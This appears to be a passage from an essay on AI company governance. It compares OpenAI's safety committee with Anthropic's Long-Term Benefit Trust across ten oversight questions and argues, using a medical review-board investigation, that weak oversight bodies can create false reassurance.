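Adding up the answers would be a mistake, because a body with good answers to nine questions is still weak if management can release a model before the body has seen the evidence.

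### OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's trust works mostly through the directors it elects, so some of the "no" entries in its column result from that design. The table reflects what was public in early December 2026.

| Question | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Refused or changed anything? | Its chair testified to two formal requests for delay. **Unknown:** which models, when and why | It has elected directors. **Unknown:** whether it has ever changed a safety decision |
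| 2. Must a release wait? | It can halt a release, and a contract gives it an "effective approval right". **Unknown:** the contract's wording | Usually no, but it must approve some risk reports |
| 3. Meetings | **Unknown** | **Unknown** |
| 4. Budget and staff | No public evidence of its own staff. **Unknown:** budget | **Unknown** |
| 5. Who can dismiss members? | **Unknown:** the rules for removing committee members | Trustees need the other trustees' support each year; a large enough shareholder majority could change the arrangement |
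| 6. Gain from a launch? | The foundation it belongs to owns 26% of the business. **Unknown:** members' full financial interests | Trustees may not own shares directly. **Unknown:** other ties, such as grants to their employers |
| 7. Technical knowledge | Yes, at least two members are AI researchers | One physicist; no trustee known mainly for AI safety |
| 8. Independent information | Its chair receives what commercial directors receive. **Unknown:** whether it knew of the warnings before the Hugging Face break-in | The trust is entitled to notice of major corporate changes. **Unknown:** whether it regularly sees test results |
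| 9. Problems fixed? | **Unknown** | **Unknown** |
| 10. Who acts if ignored? | California's attorney general can go to court and must hear in advance about material changes to its authority | The trust can replace four of seven directors. No regulator is known to have a similar agreement with Anthropic |

On this evidence, OpenAI's committee is the stronger check on a particular release, because it can stop a release and has apparently delayed two. The trust is better protected against financial temptation, and its power matters more for who will run the company in five years.

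Much of the missing information could be published easily and safely. Once a year, each body could report how many times it met, how many decisions it reviewed, how many it changed and how many problems were overdue. None of these numbers would help a hacker or a rival. Listed American companies already have to disclose how often their boards and main committees meet, but Anthropic's trust is neither a board nor a board committee, so the company's stock market listing won't resolve question 3.

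### Can a weak body do harm?

An oversight body that changes nothing can still reassure people. Employees may not report a concern because they assume the body has dealt with it, and lawmakers may put off a bill because the industry appears to have oversight already. If so, the public would be safer with no oversight body and an accurate understanding of the danger.

The medical research investigation found good evidence that false comfort occurs. Besides the fake company, the investigators invented a review board, named a dog as its president and registered the board with the federal health department through an online form. They used the board to get the fake company an official "assurance" number, which they displayed on the company's website. Kutz reports that staff at one of the real boards, which had rejected the gel, said the number gave the company credibility. Six real companies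 contacted the fake board, and one sent it a study involving surgery.

The official in charge of the register told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that it was never an endorsement and was more like a phone book. He was right about the rules, but people in the field had thought the number meant more than it did. The term "independent safety committee" is easy to misunderstand in the same way.

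Defenders of weak bodies reply that strengthening a body is easier than creating one. OpenAI's committee is one example, since it could only advise at first and later gained more power. Audit committees are another. The New York Stock Exchange began to require them in the late 1970s, and in 2002 Congress gave them control over hiring the company's auditor.

Both examples depended on outsiders with leverage. Congress acted after Enron collapsed even though it had an audit committee, and two attorneys general secured the powers of OpenAI's committee. Where nobody had that leverage, weak bodies tended to stay weak or disappear, as the advisory panels at Google and Axon did. Fourteen years after the fake study, GAO was still asking federal agencies to work out whether medical boards protect patients.

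The reply is still the better argument, because abolishing a weak committee would not create a strong regulator, and even a weak committee gives a worried employee somewhere to go and a later investigator minutes of its meetings to read. That is a reason to keep the committee, but it does not justify exaggerating what the committee does. After the 2009 investigation, the health department added notices to its website explaining that registering a board does not mean the department has judged it competent. AI developers could likewise state, wherever they mention their committee, whether it can stop a release. Lawmakers should not count a committee as a reason to delay a law until someone outside the company has checked its record. The Future of Life Institute reports that Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits of developers, which could provide such a check if the state enforces the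 requirement seriously.

If a company's new committee under the White House accord has met once by 31 January 2027, the company should report that one meeting and what the committee decided, rather than announce that an independent committee now oversees safety.
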